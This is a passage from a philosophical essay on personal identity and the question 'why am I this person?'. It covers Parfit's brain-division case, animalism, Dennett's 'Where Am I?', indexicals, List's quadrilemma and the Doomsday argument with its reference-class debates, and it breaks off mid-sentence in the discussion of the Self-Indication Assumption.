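
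Researchers have also tested Williams's stories on the public. Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity*, found that the way a case is presented affects whether people think they could survive losing their distinctive psychology. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, found that people's answers differed much less between the cases. They asked 733 people to imagine either a brain transplant or an operation that wiped the brain, sometimes followed by painful injections. In some versions the operation succeeded and in others it failed. In each of the eight versions, a majority said they would survive, even when the transplant destroyed all their memories. In follow-up experiments with 1,109 people, most still said so when told that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before and after the operation.

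Latham and colleagues suggest that people may believe in a "featureless soul", which needs neither a particular body nor any memories, or may just have a very undemanding idea of survival. They see no reason to attribute the answers to bias, since the answers are consistent. But people can be consistently wrong, and the wording may have encouraged them to say yes. In the versions with injections, the researchers asked "will you feel the pain?", which makes it easy to assume that the patient is still you. When they gave a separate name to whoever woke up and asked participants whether they were that person, 62.5% said yes. They also excluded about half the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story.

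### Dividing one person into two

Parfit's best-known case is harder to dismiss as a trick of the imagination, because the difficulty is partly arithmetical. He took it from the philosopher David Wiggins. Surgeons divide my brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have my character and seem to remember my life. Parfit considers three things that might have happened to me:

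- **I do not survive.** But people have survived the destruction of half their brain, so I should survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. "How could a double success be a failure?"
- **I survive as one of the two people.** But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make me one of these people and not the other.
- **I survive as both.** But they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. If one shot the other in a duel, we would have to ask whether it was murder or suicide.

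A soul without parts cannot divide, so it must go with the left half of the brain, the right half or neither. A believer in souls can consistently say, as Swinburne has, that one of these happens and that we can't know which. But whoever lacked my soul would remember my life just as well as the other person and be just as sure that he was me. The soul would then explain nothing about either person's memories or character, although memories were our reason for thinking that Locke's prince had moved.

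Parfit thought the idea of a soul was intelligible, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described what evidence for one might look like. In his example, a Japanese woman claims to remember being a Celtic warrior and burying a bronze bracelet beside a certain standing stone. Archaeologists dig there and find the bracelet in earth undisturbed for two thousand years. If most people could do this, and there was no other explanation, we might have to conclude that something other than a brain carries memories from one life to another. Parfit held that we have no such evidence, and plenty of evidence that the brain carries memories.

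The division case is also a problem for people who don't believe in souls but think that survival depends on identity. I can be identical with at most one person. Yet I am related to each of the two people exactly as I would be if surgeons had transplanted only one half, and we agreed that I would survive that. So everything I care about in survival can apparently hold between me and two people at once, although identity can't. Parfit said that someone who regards division as death confuses having two survivors with having none.

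Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, argued that identity can be a matter of degree, which the division case alone does not show. He imagined a range of operations that replace different proportions of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The person clearly survives if surgeons replace 1%, but the result seems to be only a replica if they replace 100%. Anyone who thinks that survival is all or nothing must believe in a critical percentage, such as 49%, beyond which the person dies. Nobody could discover that percentage, because whoever woke up would claim to be the original person in every case. Parfit thought that in the middle of the range, the question of whether the person survives has no answer. He compared it to asking whether people who start a club with the same name and rules as a defunct one have revived the old club, where we can know everything that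 happened and still have to choose what to call it.

The comparison does not fully answer Williams, because clubs cannot feel pain or wonder whether they are about to. Parfit admitted that his view is hard to believe, and suggested that we may feel there must be an answer only because we care so much about our own future. He may well be right, though this is a guess about psychology. If there is a soul, there is an answer, since the soul either stays or leaves. But it would be strange for a soul to stay through the loss of 49% of the cells and then leave when a few more were lost.

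### The animal in the chair

Shoemaker and Parfit both assume that I would go with my brain. Animalists, such as the philosophers Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon, disagree. They think that I am a human organism and that my brain is one of its organs. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) gives their main argument:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
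3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. So you are that animal.

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, concludes that anyone who denies that we are animals must deny that there are human animals, deny that they can think, or deny that we are the thinking things located where we are. Few people want to deny that there are human animals. Someone who believes in souls can say that the soul thinks and the animal doesn't, but must then say whether chimpanzees have souls or can't think either. The third option implies that you and a human animal are in the same place, thinking all the same thoughts. If you are convinced that you are not the animal, the animal is convinced that it isn't either, and it is not clear how you could know that you aren't the one making the mistake.

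The main objection to animalism comes from brain transplants. When surgeons take out Brown's brain, the animal stays on the table with an empty skull, so an animalist must say that Brown stays too. In *To be human is to be animal*, Olson explains that most philosophers reject animalism for this reason. If you would go with your brain, you can do something no animal can, so you aren't an animal. An animalist can reply, using Parfit's conclusion, that what we care about might go with the brain even if we don't. Brownson, the person who ends up with Brown's brain, would love Brown's wife and worry about Brown's debts without being Brown.

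Someone who thinks she is a brain can also answer the argument about the chair. She can say that the animal thinks only in the sense that it has a part that thinks, as a car is noisy because its engine is. Then only the brain thinks in the strict sense. But she must also accept that she weighs less than two kilograms and that her friends have never seen her.

Others say that a person is distinct from the animal but made of the same matter, and lasts only as long as a certain pattern of memory and character. They say the two share a single set of thoughts, as a statue and its clay share a single weight. This avoids counting every thought twice, but you might still wonder which of the two you are. Brueckner and Buford reply in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology* that Olson's argument relies on an implausible premise about what we can know. Harold Noonan has suggested that "I" refers to the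 person by convention, even when the animal says it. That would solve the problem, though it seems rather ad hoc.

Animalists have a similar problem. If the animal thinks, then apparently so does its head, and so does all of it except one finger. Animalists must explain why these aren't extra thinkers in the chair, and their opponents may be able to use the same explanation. So the argument is good against the view that a person is a soul sharing a chair with a thinking animal, but less decisive against the view that a person is a brain or a pattern.

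These views disagree about most of the imagined operations:

| What I am | Surgeons move my whole brain | Williams's machine exchanges the information in two brains | Surgeons put each half of my brain in a different body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An animal | I stay behind with an empty skull | I stay, with somebody else's memories | I stay behind with an empty skull |
| A brain | I go with it | I stay | No clear answer |
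| A psychological pattern | I go with the brain | I go to the other body | Both people continue the pattern, but I can't be both |
| A soul | I go wherever my soul goes | I go wherever my soul goes | I go with one half or with neither, and nobody can tell |

A believer in souls can fill in the bottom row only by guessing where the soul would go, and she will usually guess that it follows the brain or the memories. The stories therefore give her no independent evidence that souls exist.

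### Where I seem to be

In *Where Am I?*, Dennett (1978) tells a story in which surgeons in Houston remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat, connected by radio to the nerves in his empty skull. When he goes to look at it, he tries to think of himself as floating in the vat while his own eyes stare in at him, because as a physicalist he believes his thoughts are happening there. He can't convince himself, because he seems to be standing outside the glass.

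In "Where Am I?", Daniel Dennett wonders whether he is where his body is, where his brain is, or wherever he thinks he is. People can be wrong about where they are, which is a problem for the last answer, though it sounds attractive. For example, technicians who handle dangerous materials with remote-controlled metal hands can feel as if they were inside the sealed chamber when they are outside it.

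His body is later working a mile under Tulsa when the radio links fail. One moment he seems to be trapped underground, and the next he seems to be in Houston without a body. The narrator triumphantly announces a proof of the soul. He argues that he has travelled between the two cities at the speed of light without gaining any mass, so whatever travelled must be immaterial. The proof is comic because nothing has travelled. His brain was in Houston all along, and only his sense of where he was changed when it stopped receiving signals from Tulsa.

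Where I seem to be depends largely on where my senses get their information. This does not settle what I am, even in illusions where people seem to leave their bodies. Ismael, in *What Am I?*, admits that Dennett's story shook her physicalism when she first read it, because it convinced her that "I" could refer neither to her body nor to her brain. She also explains that such stories are easy to follow because I can think of myself as the owner of these thoughts without thinking about any brain or body, and so can imagine both changing while "I" stays the same. I could imagine this even if the owner of the thoughts were a brain, just as I can imagine the writer of an anonymous letter with many different faces although she has only one.

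A person can be right to say "I am not my body" even if she has no soul. If she is a brain, she could in principle leave the rest of her body behind. If she is a psychological pattern, she differs even from her brain, as a tune differs from the piano it is played on. But even if a body swap is possible, it would happen to someone who already exists, so it would not show that she could have been born as someone else.

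## Why I am this person and not another

Someone can accept that she is not a soul placed in a body and still wonder why she is this person and not another. The usual way to dissolve this question starts from the word "I". Suppose Anna asks it.

1. "I" refers to whoever uses it, so when Anna says "I", she is talking about Anna.
2. When Anna says "I am Anna", this is therefore true simply because Anna is Anna.
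3. Anna could not have been somebody else, because nothing could have been a different thing from the thing it is.
4. Only something separate from the body, such as a soul, could have gone to one body and not another, and there are no souls.
5. So once we know how Anna came to exist, there is no further fact to explain about why she is this person.

On this view, asking "Why am I Anna?" is like asking why this oak is this oak. We can ask why an oak is growing beside the gate, since the acorn might have fallen somewhere else, but nobody wonders why the tree didn't turn out to be the oak across the road.

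A believer in souls can accept the first three steps. If Anna is a soul, she could not have been any other soul, but she might have had a different body. Only step 4 rules that out, so the dissolving answer is no stronger than the case against souls. It adds only that, if there are no souls, there is no further question about why Anna is this person and not another.

### Different parents

Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity* that nobody could have had different parents, although many people think they might have been born to other parents or in another century. We could conceivably *discover* that Queen Elizabeth II was the daughter of President Truman and his wife. But if her parents really were the king and queen, she could not have been the Trumans' child. Even if the Trumans had had a daughter who looked just like her and took the British throne, Kripke thinks that daughter would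 have been another woman, and Elizabeth might never have existed. Elizabeth could have become a pauper, because we can follow her actual life up to a certain day and imagine it going differently from then on, but there is no day after which her parents could have been different people.

This helps explain why the question seems open. I don't remember my birth, so I can imagine finding out that the hospital mixed up two babies. I can easily confuse this with the idea that I might have had other parents even if the hospital made no mistake.

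Kripke relies mostly on his readers' judgement, and admits that many of them will not be convinced. In a footnote he adds "something like proof", which uses tables:

1. A carpenter makes table B from one block of wood. Suppose he had also made table D from a second block.
2. B and D would have been two tables.
3. Things that are two could not have been one.
4. So if he had made only D, D still would not have been B.

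This shows that B could not have been D. To conclude that B could not have come from the second block, we also have to assume that any table made from that block would have been D. The matching assumption about people is that a given egg and sperm can produce only one particular person. Identical twins are a counterexample, so the proof works less well for people than for tables.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit made a more modest claim, about what would have happened rather than what could have. If your parents had conceived a child at least a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have come from a different egg, and you would never have existed. The date matters only because it affects which egg and sperm combine. If a clinic had frozen the egg and sperm you came from and combined them ten years later, the child might well have been you.

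If a person began to exist with the cells her body came from, she wasn't born in the fourteenth century because those cells did not exist then, and no baby born at the time would have been her. Someone who thinks a person is a soul can agree that her body had to come from those cells but insist that she might have had another body.

### Imagining being Napoleon

Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, calls "I might have been somebody else" a "very primitive and very real thought". In "Imagination and the Self", a lecture first published by the British Academy (1967), he examines how far this thought can go. If my parents had emigrated when I was two, I would have grown up differently, but I would still have been me. Perhaps I might also have had other parents, or lived in another century. People stop imagining such changes at different points, depending partly on what matters to them. The Guardians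 in Plato's ideal city never knew who their parents were, so they could easily have imagined having different ones, but they would have found it harder to imagine never having been Guardians. A person who doesn't stop anywhere ends up with an "I" that has no body, past or character.

Williams then points out that I might never have existed. If I am only this bare "I", it is hard to see what the universe would have been missing, because nothing distinguishes one bare "I" from another. The idea that I might have been Napoleon has the same problem. If another world's Napoleon were exactly like ours except that he was me, all I could bring him would be a centre of consciousness, which the real Napoleon already had. Williams thinks Leibniz may have been making this point when he told a man who wished to be King of China that he was only wishing that he would vanish and that China would have a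 king.

The thought that I might have been someone else seems to make sense partly because I can imagine it. When I imagine being Napoleon, I picture the battlefield at Austerlitz as he would have seen it, with my hand in my tunic. Williams compares this to acting. When Charles Boyer played Napoleon in a film, nobody took this as evidence that Boyer might have *been* Napoleon. The performance involved only the actor and the emperor, and my imagining likewise involves only me and Napoleon, with no bare "I" that might have belonged to either of us. Velleman (2009), in *Self to Self*, notes that the usual description adds to the confusion, because "imagining that I am Napoleon" sounds like imagining that two people are identical.

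Özdemir (2023), in *Possibility, Personal Identity, and the First-Person Perspective*, is not persuaded. He says that he can imagine seeing the world through Vincent van Gogh's eyes without imagining any change in the world itself, and he takes this as a reason to deny that he is identical with his body. But, as Williams complained, it is hard to say what would be different if nothing in the world were.

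Williams explains well why the thought is so tempting, but a person can be puzzled without imagining being anyone else. She may simply notice that, of all the experiences in the world, these are the ones she is having.

### What a complete description leaves out

*A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness* (List, 2023) quotes a 1965 passage in which Nagel describes this puzzle. Nagel imagines a description of the entire world that never uses words such as "I", "here" or "now". It includes every physical object and every person, Thomas Nagel among them, with all their memories, thoughts and sensations. The description distinguishes each person from everybody else, but it still seems to leave out "which of the various persons in the world I am".

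In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel developed the puzzle with the idea of an *objective self*. When I think about the world as a whole, I try not to favour any position in it, and I come across myself as one person among billions. It can then seem astonishing that I, the subject surveying the world, am merely that person. Nagel called this subject the objective self. He thought it was the same person thinking in a detached way, which anyone can do, and not a soul or a second thing inside him.

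The astonishment at being this particular person is real, but it may come from describing the world without marking one's own place in it. A town map with no "you are here" marker can show every street, and even a small figure on a corner reading a map, yet the woman reading it may not know that she is the figure. When she looks up and reads the street sign, she learns something important to her, but the map had not left out any part of the town.

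David Lewis described a more extreme case in 1979. Two gods know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought it was possible that neither knew which of the two he was. Since they already know every fact about the world, he concluded that a god who learned which one he was could not be learning another fact about the world.

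### The torn bag of sugar

John Perry's best-known example of the same thing, also from 1979, takes place in a supermarket. Perry follows a trail of sugar up and down the aisles, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he is making a mess. Eventually Perry realises that he is the shopper. He has believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag is making a mess, but he stops and straightens the bag in his trolley only when he thinks "*I* am making a mess".

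*Indexicals* are words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry argued that we can't replace them with names or descriptions without losing something that explains what people do. He concluded that in the supermarket he had come to believe the same thing in a new way, not that there was an extra fact.

Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, gives similar cases for "now" and "this". I may know that the meeting starts at three but stay in my chair because I don't realise it is three *now*. I may know that piece 456 completes the hat in a jigsaw but fail to pick it up because I don't realise *this* is piece 456. Nobody thinks there is an additional fact about the jigsaw as to which piece is "this".

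A few philosophers think indexicals are not even special in this way. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but somebody who wants to send a missile to Hesperus may do nothing because she doesn't know that they are the same planet. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor argue that Perry's case is another example of this. In Magidor's example, she intends Oxfam to get a donation and reaches into her pocket without thinking about herself. Morgan accepts that people can act without "I"-thoughts, but not without "now"-thoughts, partly because we have to explain why somebody acts at one time and not another.

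If this is right, thinking of oneself as "I" is less essential to action than Perry's story suggests. In any case, we can explain why people need indexicals without supposing that they express facts that other words cannot.

### The experiences that are live

The philosopher Benj Hellie thinks this explanation leaves something out. His "vertiginous question" is why, of all the subjects there are, the one whose experiences are "live" is the one called Benj Hellie. The obvious answer is that Hellie's experiences are live for Hellie, and each other person's are live for that person. Hellie replies with a parable that contrasts two situations. In one, a subject surveys everybody's experiences together, with none standing out. In the other, the subject is inside a single point of view. The obvious answer fits the first situation, but Hellie thinks the second is much more like being conscious.

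In *A Puzzle about Further Facts*, Conitzer (2018) uses a woman called Fonda to test whether anyone can tell, from the inside, that this liveness is a further fact.

- **Case A.** Fonda watches a simulated world on a monitor, which shows the view of one of its inhabitants, Alpha. She reasons that besides the code for the simulated physics, there must be code that selects Alpha's view for the screen.
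- **Case B.** She puts on a virtual-reality headset that shows her Alpha's view, and becomes so absorbed that she forgets everything about the outside world. She still thinks that something beyond the physics must determine why this view is the one she has.
- **Case C.** She is out for a walk in the ordinary world and has the same thought about her own point of view.

Fonda is clearly right in case A. In case B her conclusion is true, since a programmer could have given her another inhabitant's view. But she has forgotten about the headset, and her evidence seems no better than it is in case C. Conitzer allows that her reasoning may be good in all three cases, but he thinks that if it fails in case C, it most plausibly already fails in case B. That seems right, and it means a strong feeling that "it could have been another view" is poor evidence, because Fonda would have that feeling whether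 or not there was a headset.

Caspar Hare takes the liveness at face value. McDaniel (2012), in *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, a review of Hare's book, explains that Hare believes in a basic property of *being present* that only the things I perceive and feel have. Other people exist and have minds, but their pains are not present. Hare means that my pains are simply present, not just present to me as yours are to you.

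This gives "I might have been someone else" a clear meaning without assuming a soul. It means someone else's experiences might have been the present ones. Hare imagines that he dies a contented philosopher who has eaten eggs all his life, and that the present experiences are then those of a battery hen. He doesn't have to suppose that the philosopher *becomes* the hen, or that anything passes between them.

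You will naturally object that your experiences are the present ones, not Hare's. He can answer that each of us is correct from our own point of view. But then his view is hard to distinguish from the view that each person's experiences are present to that person. McDaniel raises the related problem that there may be a whole family of properties like presence, one for each subject, and Hare may have noticed only his own. Hare's view also makes it a genuine question why the one with present experiences is Caspar Hare, but he can't answer it.

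### Why is it now?

"Why is it now?" is a similar question about time. A complete history would list every event with its date, but it would not include which of them is happening now. *B-theorists* answer that "now" just refers to the time when someone says it, so there is nothing more to explain. *A-theorists* think that one time really is the present, regardless of who is speaking or when.

Many philosophers find it believable that one time is privileged, but hardly any think that one person is. Kit Fine remarks that it has seemed "metaphysically preposterous" to suppose that, of all people, I am special. Conitzer (2020), in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, thinks that A-theorists, who hold that the present is privileged, can't justify treating times and people differently. One of their main arguments is that the experience I am having is present in a way that yesterday's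 trip through airport security is not. Conitzer replies that his friend David's breakfast in Australia isn't present in that way either, although it is happening at the same time. If the argument works, it singles out one person as well as one time.

People may find a privileged time easier to accept because everyone alive today agrees about what time it is now, whereas no two people agree about who is "I". But that agreement holds only among people living at the same time, since Napoleon at Austerlitz would have given another date. Conitzer doesn't say whether we should accept both privileges or neither. Since a privileged person is so hard to believe in, his comparison seems at least as likely to make people doubt the privileged time as to make them accept the privileged person. And people who wonder why it is now don't usually conclude that something non-physical has entered the present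 moment.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

List offers a way to work out what each response costs. He sets out four claims that all look plausible:

| Claim | What it says | Who rejects it | What rejecting it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person realism | Every conscious subject has first-person facts, such as "I am in pain" | Most physicalists and dualists | There is no fact that I am this person beyond the facts about the person |
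| Non-solipsism | There is more than one conscious subject | Hare, on List's reading | Other people's experiences lack something that mine have |
| Non-fragmentation | All the facts in a world can hold together | Fine's "fragmentalist", whose view he describes without endorsing | Reality is not coherent as a whole |
| One world | Reality is a single world | List, tentatively | There are as many worlds as there are subjects |

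Suppose Anna is in pain and Bea is not. Those two facts are compatible. But if each woman also has her own first-person fact, then reality includes both "I am in pain" and "I am not in pain", which cannot both hold from any single point of view. So either only one of the women has first-person facts, or reality contains incompatible facts, or the women's first-person facts belong to different worlds, or there are no first-person facts.

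An anonymous reviewer suggested to List that the conflict disappears if we say that "I am in pain" is true from one point of view and false from another. List answered that this holds whichever point of view we take, so it is a third-person fact and not the sort he meant. His reply is fair, but it shows how strong the first claim is. A person who agreed only that experience always belongs to someone may not have meant to accept that claim.

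List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, argues that if we move from Anna's point of view to Bea's, the first-person facts change while all the third-person facts stay the same. So the third-person facts do not settle the first-person ones, and if physical facts are all third-personal, physicalism leaves something out. But the same reasoning applies to places. "It is raining here" may be true in Bergen and false in Cairo on the same day, yet a global weather report that covers both cities leaves out no rain. Someone who thinks that "I" only presents ordinary facts in a special way can likewise say that a full third-person description of Anna and Bea leaves out no facts.

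A first-person realist will answer that an experience such as pain, unlike weather, exists only from the point of view of whoever has it. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes a tradition in which all enquiry begins with first-person facts, and we reach third-person facts by ignoring whatever belongs to only one perspective. On that view, Nagel's description leaves out who I am because whoever wrote it removed it. But the other side can accept this account of how the description was made and still deny that what was removed was a fact.

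In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, List (2022) proposes that each subject has her own world. These worlds share all their third-person facts and are equally real, but only one is present for each subject. This avoids solipsism, but a complete catalogue of these worlds would leave out which one is mine, so Nagel's question arises again.

The view that the gap lies only in how the fact is presented seems the best of the four options. It explains why Perry had to think "I", it treats "I" like "here" and "this", and it doesn't require a privileged person or billions of worlds. But many people will find one consequence hard to accept. If Anna is in agony, it can seem to her that the most important fact in the world is that this is happening to *her*, and on this view that is the same fact as Anna's being in agony. Those who posit a further fact, however, still can't tell her why it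 holds.

### Why I am this soul

Nagel's description could include every soul, with its whole history and the body it belongs to, and still leave out which soul is me. Souls therefore don't help people who find the dissolving answer unsatisfying, though such people sometimes conclude that they must have one. List counts traditional dualists among those who reject first-person realism, because they too describe a single world of things and their properties.

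Suppose Anna hears that she is Anna because her soul, number 4,017, went to Anna's body. She can then ask why she is soul 4,017. There are two ways to reply:

- She is that soul, and nothing could have been a different thing from the thing it is. But this is the dissolving answer again, and a physicalist can give it about a living body without mentioning souls.
- Something further inside the soul makes it hers. But then she can ask why she has that further thing, and so on without end.

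A soul would make some difference, since there could then be a reason why Anna has this body and not Bea's. Swinburne could also answer Williams that if I had never existed, the universe would have lacked a particular soul, even if no description could distinguish it from another. But these answers explain which soul exists and where it went, and Anna was asking why any of them is *her*. Fonda is in the position that believers in souls say we are all in, since she is outside the simulated world and could have had another inhabitant's view. The programmer can tell her why her headset shows Alpha's view, but she can still take it off and wonder why she is Fonda.

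## Whether treating oneself as a random sample assumes a soul

Some philosophers and physicists reason as if they were picked at random from all the people who will ever live, and so might have been anybody. On this assumption, facts about themselves are evidence about everyone else, just as a spoonful of soup is evidence about the pot. Critics reply that a person could be a random pick only if something, such as a soul, went to that person's body and might have gone to another.

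### The Doomsday argument

The best-known calculation of this kind is the *Doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie put forward in the 1980s. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets it out with round numbers, roughly as follows:

1. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so my *birth rank*, my place in the order of all human births, is about 60 billion.
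2. Suppose that the number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion.
3. If I am a random member of that total, my chance of having any particular rank is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second.
4. So my actual rank is a thousand times more likely if humanity ends early.
5. So I should multiply the odds of an early end by a thousand.

Someone who gave an early end a 50% chance should now give it 99.9%, and someone who gave it 1% should give it about 91%. The starting figure has to come from ordinary evidence, for example about wars and asteroids.

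Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's book *The End of the World* in the London Review of Books (1999), explains the reasoning with an urn that contains either 10 or 100 numbered balls. I am ten times more likely to draw ball 3 at random if there are 10 balls than if there are 100, so if I draw it, I should become more confident that there are only 10. Nobody disputes this, but Greenberg denies that a person's birth rank is like the number on the ball.

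### Souls waiting for bodies

Nobody picked me from among all human beings the way someone draws a ball from an urn. My parents had a child, and I am that child. If I could only have come from one particular egg and sperm, I could not have been the 150-trillionth human being.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, wrote that the calculation is hard to justify outside "a religious image where souls wait for God to choose their bodies". Tomasik quotes this with approval in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. A commenter on *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a LessWrong post, makes the same complaint. The commenter denies that a certain person being very unusual and my being that person are two separate facts that would be surprising together. On this view, the person exists and sees the world from where they are, and "I" refers to them.

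In *Are We Typical?*, the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007) criticize treating oneself as a random sample, without mentioning souls. They imagine theories that predict different numbers of intelligent beings on Jupiter. If I were a random intelligent being in the solar system, finding that I am human would count against any theory that predicts a great many Jovians. Hartle and Srednicki call this reasoning the "selection fallacy", because no selection took place. They think we should judge the theory by whether it predicts the right number of humans.

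Greenberg also argues that two assumptions of the Doomsday argument conflict. The first is that I was equally likely to have any birth rank, including ranks in the trillions. The second is that I was certain to exist even if humanity ended early, since otherwise a short history would have made my existence less likely. But most of the people in a long history would not exist in a short one, so a person picked at random from the long history could not be certain to exist in both.

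A soul could meet both conditions if God had decided to give it a body whatever happened and then picked the body at random. This is probably why the argument makes people think of souls.

### Hanson's four universes

Hanson uses a small example to show how much depends on who I suppose I might have been. Each of four universes has four places and five moments, which makes twenty slots, and each slot holds dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman (a descendant of humans who has spread into space). The universes have these histories:

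- Humans never evolve.
- One human appears at the third moment, and then only monkeys remain.
- Humans fill three slots, displace the monkeys and die out.
- Humans fill three slots, and at the last moment posthumans fill four more.

The universes are initially equally likely. Suppose all I know is that I am a human at the third moment. This rules out the universe without humans and fits the others equally well, since each has exactly one human at that moment. By the ordinary method, the probability that humans die out early is therefore 1/3.

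To treat myself as a random sample, I divide each universe's probability equally among the slots I might have occupied. If I might have been any human or posthuman, there is one such slot in the universe where humans die early, three where they die later and seven where they spread into space. The probability of early doom is then

1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/7) = 21/31, or about 68%.

Hanson's article gives this as 72%, which is a slip in the arithmetic. The group of things I might have been is my *reference class*, and changing it changes the answer:

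| Reference class | Slots if humans die early, die later, or spread into space | Probability of early doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans and posthumans | 1, 3, 7 | 68% |
| Humans only | 1, 3, 3 | 60% |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 8, 6, 10 | 32% |
| Any piece of matter | 20, 20, 20 | 33% |

Hanson suggests the last row for anyone who insists on treating themselves as a random sample. The atoms that make up a human could have made up a rock, so in that sense "I could have been a rock". On this assumption, the doomsday effect disappears.

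The alarming result disappears because he gave every universe the same number of slots, and he admits that the method is hard to use when universes differ in size. Letting "I" range over rocks also probably doesn't make the picture less like one of souls, because an "I" that might have been a rock has even less to do with my body and history than one that might have been a medieval farmer. The table does show that the alarming result depends on the choice of reference class, and the physics of these universes gives no reason to prefer one class over another.

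### Uncertainty without a lottery

In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that the calculation doesn't need a lottery or a "time-travelling stochastic stork" that delivers people to random centuries. Its central rule, which he calls the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, is that I should reason as if I were a random sample from all the observers in my reference class. If a tenth of them have some property and I don't yet know whether I have it, I should be 10% confident that I do.

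Bostrom considers the question "How could I have been a 16th century human?" and answers that the rule doesn't imply I could have been. The rule is about how confident I should be, and it applies whether or not there is a possible world in which I am Leonardo da Vinci.

Bostrom gives a better illustration in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, his reply to another critic, George Sowers. He supposes that a certain percentage of people have a particular sequence in their "junk" DNA, with no noticeable effect. Until I take a test, my confidence that I have the sequence should equal that percentage. Yet nobody assigned me my DNA at random, and I may not have been able to exist with different DNA.

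This also deals with the worry about my parents. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, distinguishes what could have happened from what might be true for all I know. In his example, a poker player who believes that everything happens necessarily gets ten royal flushes in a row. We should still suspect the player of cheating, even though on the player's view the hands could not have been different. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that no physical process selected us, but thinks we may calculate as if one had. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use the example of a television game with a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant can give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that the producers chose the winning door at random.

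So a person can treat themselves as a random sample without believing in souls. Defenders of the Doomsday argument still have to explain why my birth rank is like an untested piece of DNA, since I have always known roughly when I live.

### Amnesia and shop tickets

Bostrom tries to close this gap with a story about amnesia. I wake up with no idea when I live, and I learn that a bomb will kill everyone after either 100 billion or 100 trillion births. If I then found out that my birth rank was above 100 billion, I would be certain of the larger total. If I instead found out that it was below 100 billion, I would have to become more confident of the smaller total, because if one answer would raise my confidence in the larger total, the other must lower it. After learning my rank, I know the same things as people without amnesia, so it seems they should believe what I do.

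The patient is an ordinary person who has lost some information, so the story doesn't require a soul. But Hanson thinks that waking up with amnesia is itself evidence. He imagines a musician who wakes in a hotel room remembering only that he is on tour. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but they spend three times as long in hotels on tour as the others do, so he should give himself an even chance of having a lasting career. In the same way, a person who can't remember when he lives should at first be unusually hopeful about the human future, because a long history contains more people who might wake up like this. Learning that his birth rank is low then only returns him to the ordinary estimate. Bostrom and Hanson therefore disagree about what the patient should believe before he learns his rank, and that disagreement doesn't depend on whether he has a soul.

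Commenters on *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* argue about a shop that gives each customer a numbered ticket. One takes ticket 20 and asks why he should conclude that the shop will close soon. Another describes a town where half the shops never close, and so never restart their numbering, while the other half open at nine and close at five. Someone who walks into a shop there at random and gets ticket 20 has good evidence that it closes at five.

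That inference is sound, but it doesn't help much against the charge that treating oneself as a random sample assumes a soul. The customer existed before she walked in, and she could have come at another time or chosen another shop. The critics say the same isn't true of someone being born. Bostrom's DNA example is a better answer, because nobody existed before having their DNA.

Another commenter points out that if everybody who ever lives said "I am in the final 95% of humans to be born", 95% of them would be right. This is true, and it doesn't depend on souls existing either. But it doesn't follow that each speaker should be 95% confident, since they may know something relevant about themselves. Greenberg warns, with an example from medical statistics, that a higher proportion of people might die each year in Florida than in Georgia even if Florida were safer at every age, because more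 Floridians were old.

### Which group do I belong to?

Bostrom does not think the Doomsday argument succeeds. He imagines a dungeon where a machine tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands tails or a hundred if it lands heads, each in a numbered cell. One of them wakes up and later learns that she is in cell 7. If her reference class includes everybody in the dungeon, she should now be 10/11 confident that the coin landed tails. But Bostrom thinks she may reasonably include only people at moments when they know that they are in one of the first ten cells, in which case her confidence should stay at 1/2. He concludes that the choice of reference class is partly subjective, like other starting assumptions in probability, and that the Doomsday argument doesn't compel anyone who chooses a different class from the one it uses.

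The statistician Radford Neal finds this unacceptable. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he considers descendants who put computers in their brains before they colonise the galaxy. He argues that whether to count them as human is at most an ethical question, and that the answer shouldn't affect how likely they are to colonise it. That seems right, and it is a stronger objection to the Doomsday argument than the one about souls.

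The two objections are connected, though. If souls existed, the things I might have been would form a natural group, the bodies with souls. Without souls, it is much less clear which things belong in the group. Tomasik doubts that physics contains a category of "observer", and asks whether such a category would include a short program that prints one of its own variables, or an arrow that points at itself.

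Brewer and colleagues reply that a reference class has no special connection with consciousness. If we studied one rock to draw conclusions about rocks in general, the reference class would be the objects that rock could represent. They also argue that any large enough class leads to the same substantive conclusions. The two largest classes in Hanson's example give nearly the same answer, but this is weak support because his universes are all the same size.

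### Existence as evidence

Olum accepts that a low birth rank favours a short history, but he thinks the Doomsday argument leaves out something that favours a long one. If 200 trillion people will ever live, there are a thousand times as many people whom I might turn out to be as there are if the total is 200 billion. My existence is therefore evidence for the larger total, a principle that Bostrom named the *Self-Indication Assumption*. For a total of *N* people, the calculation is

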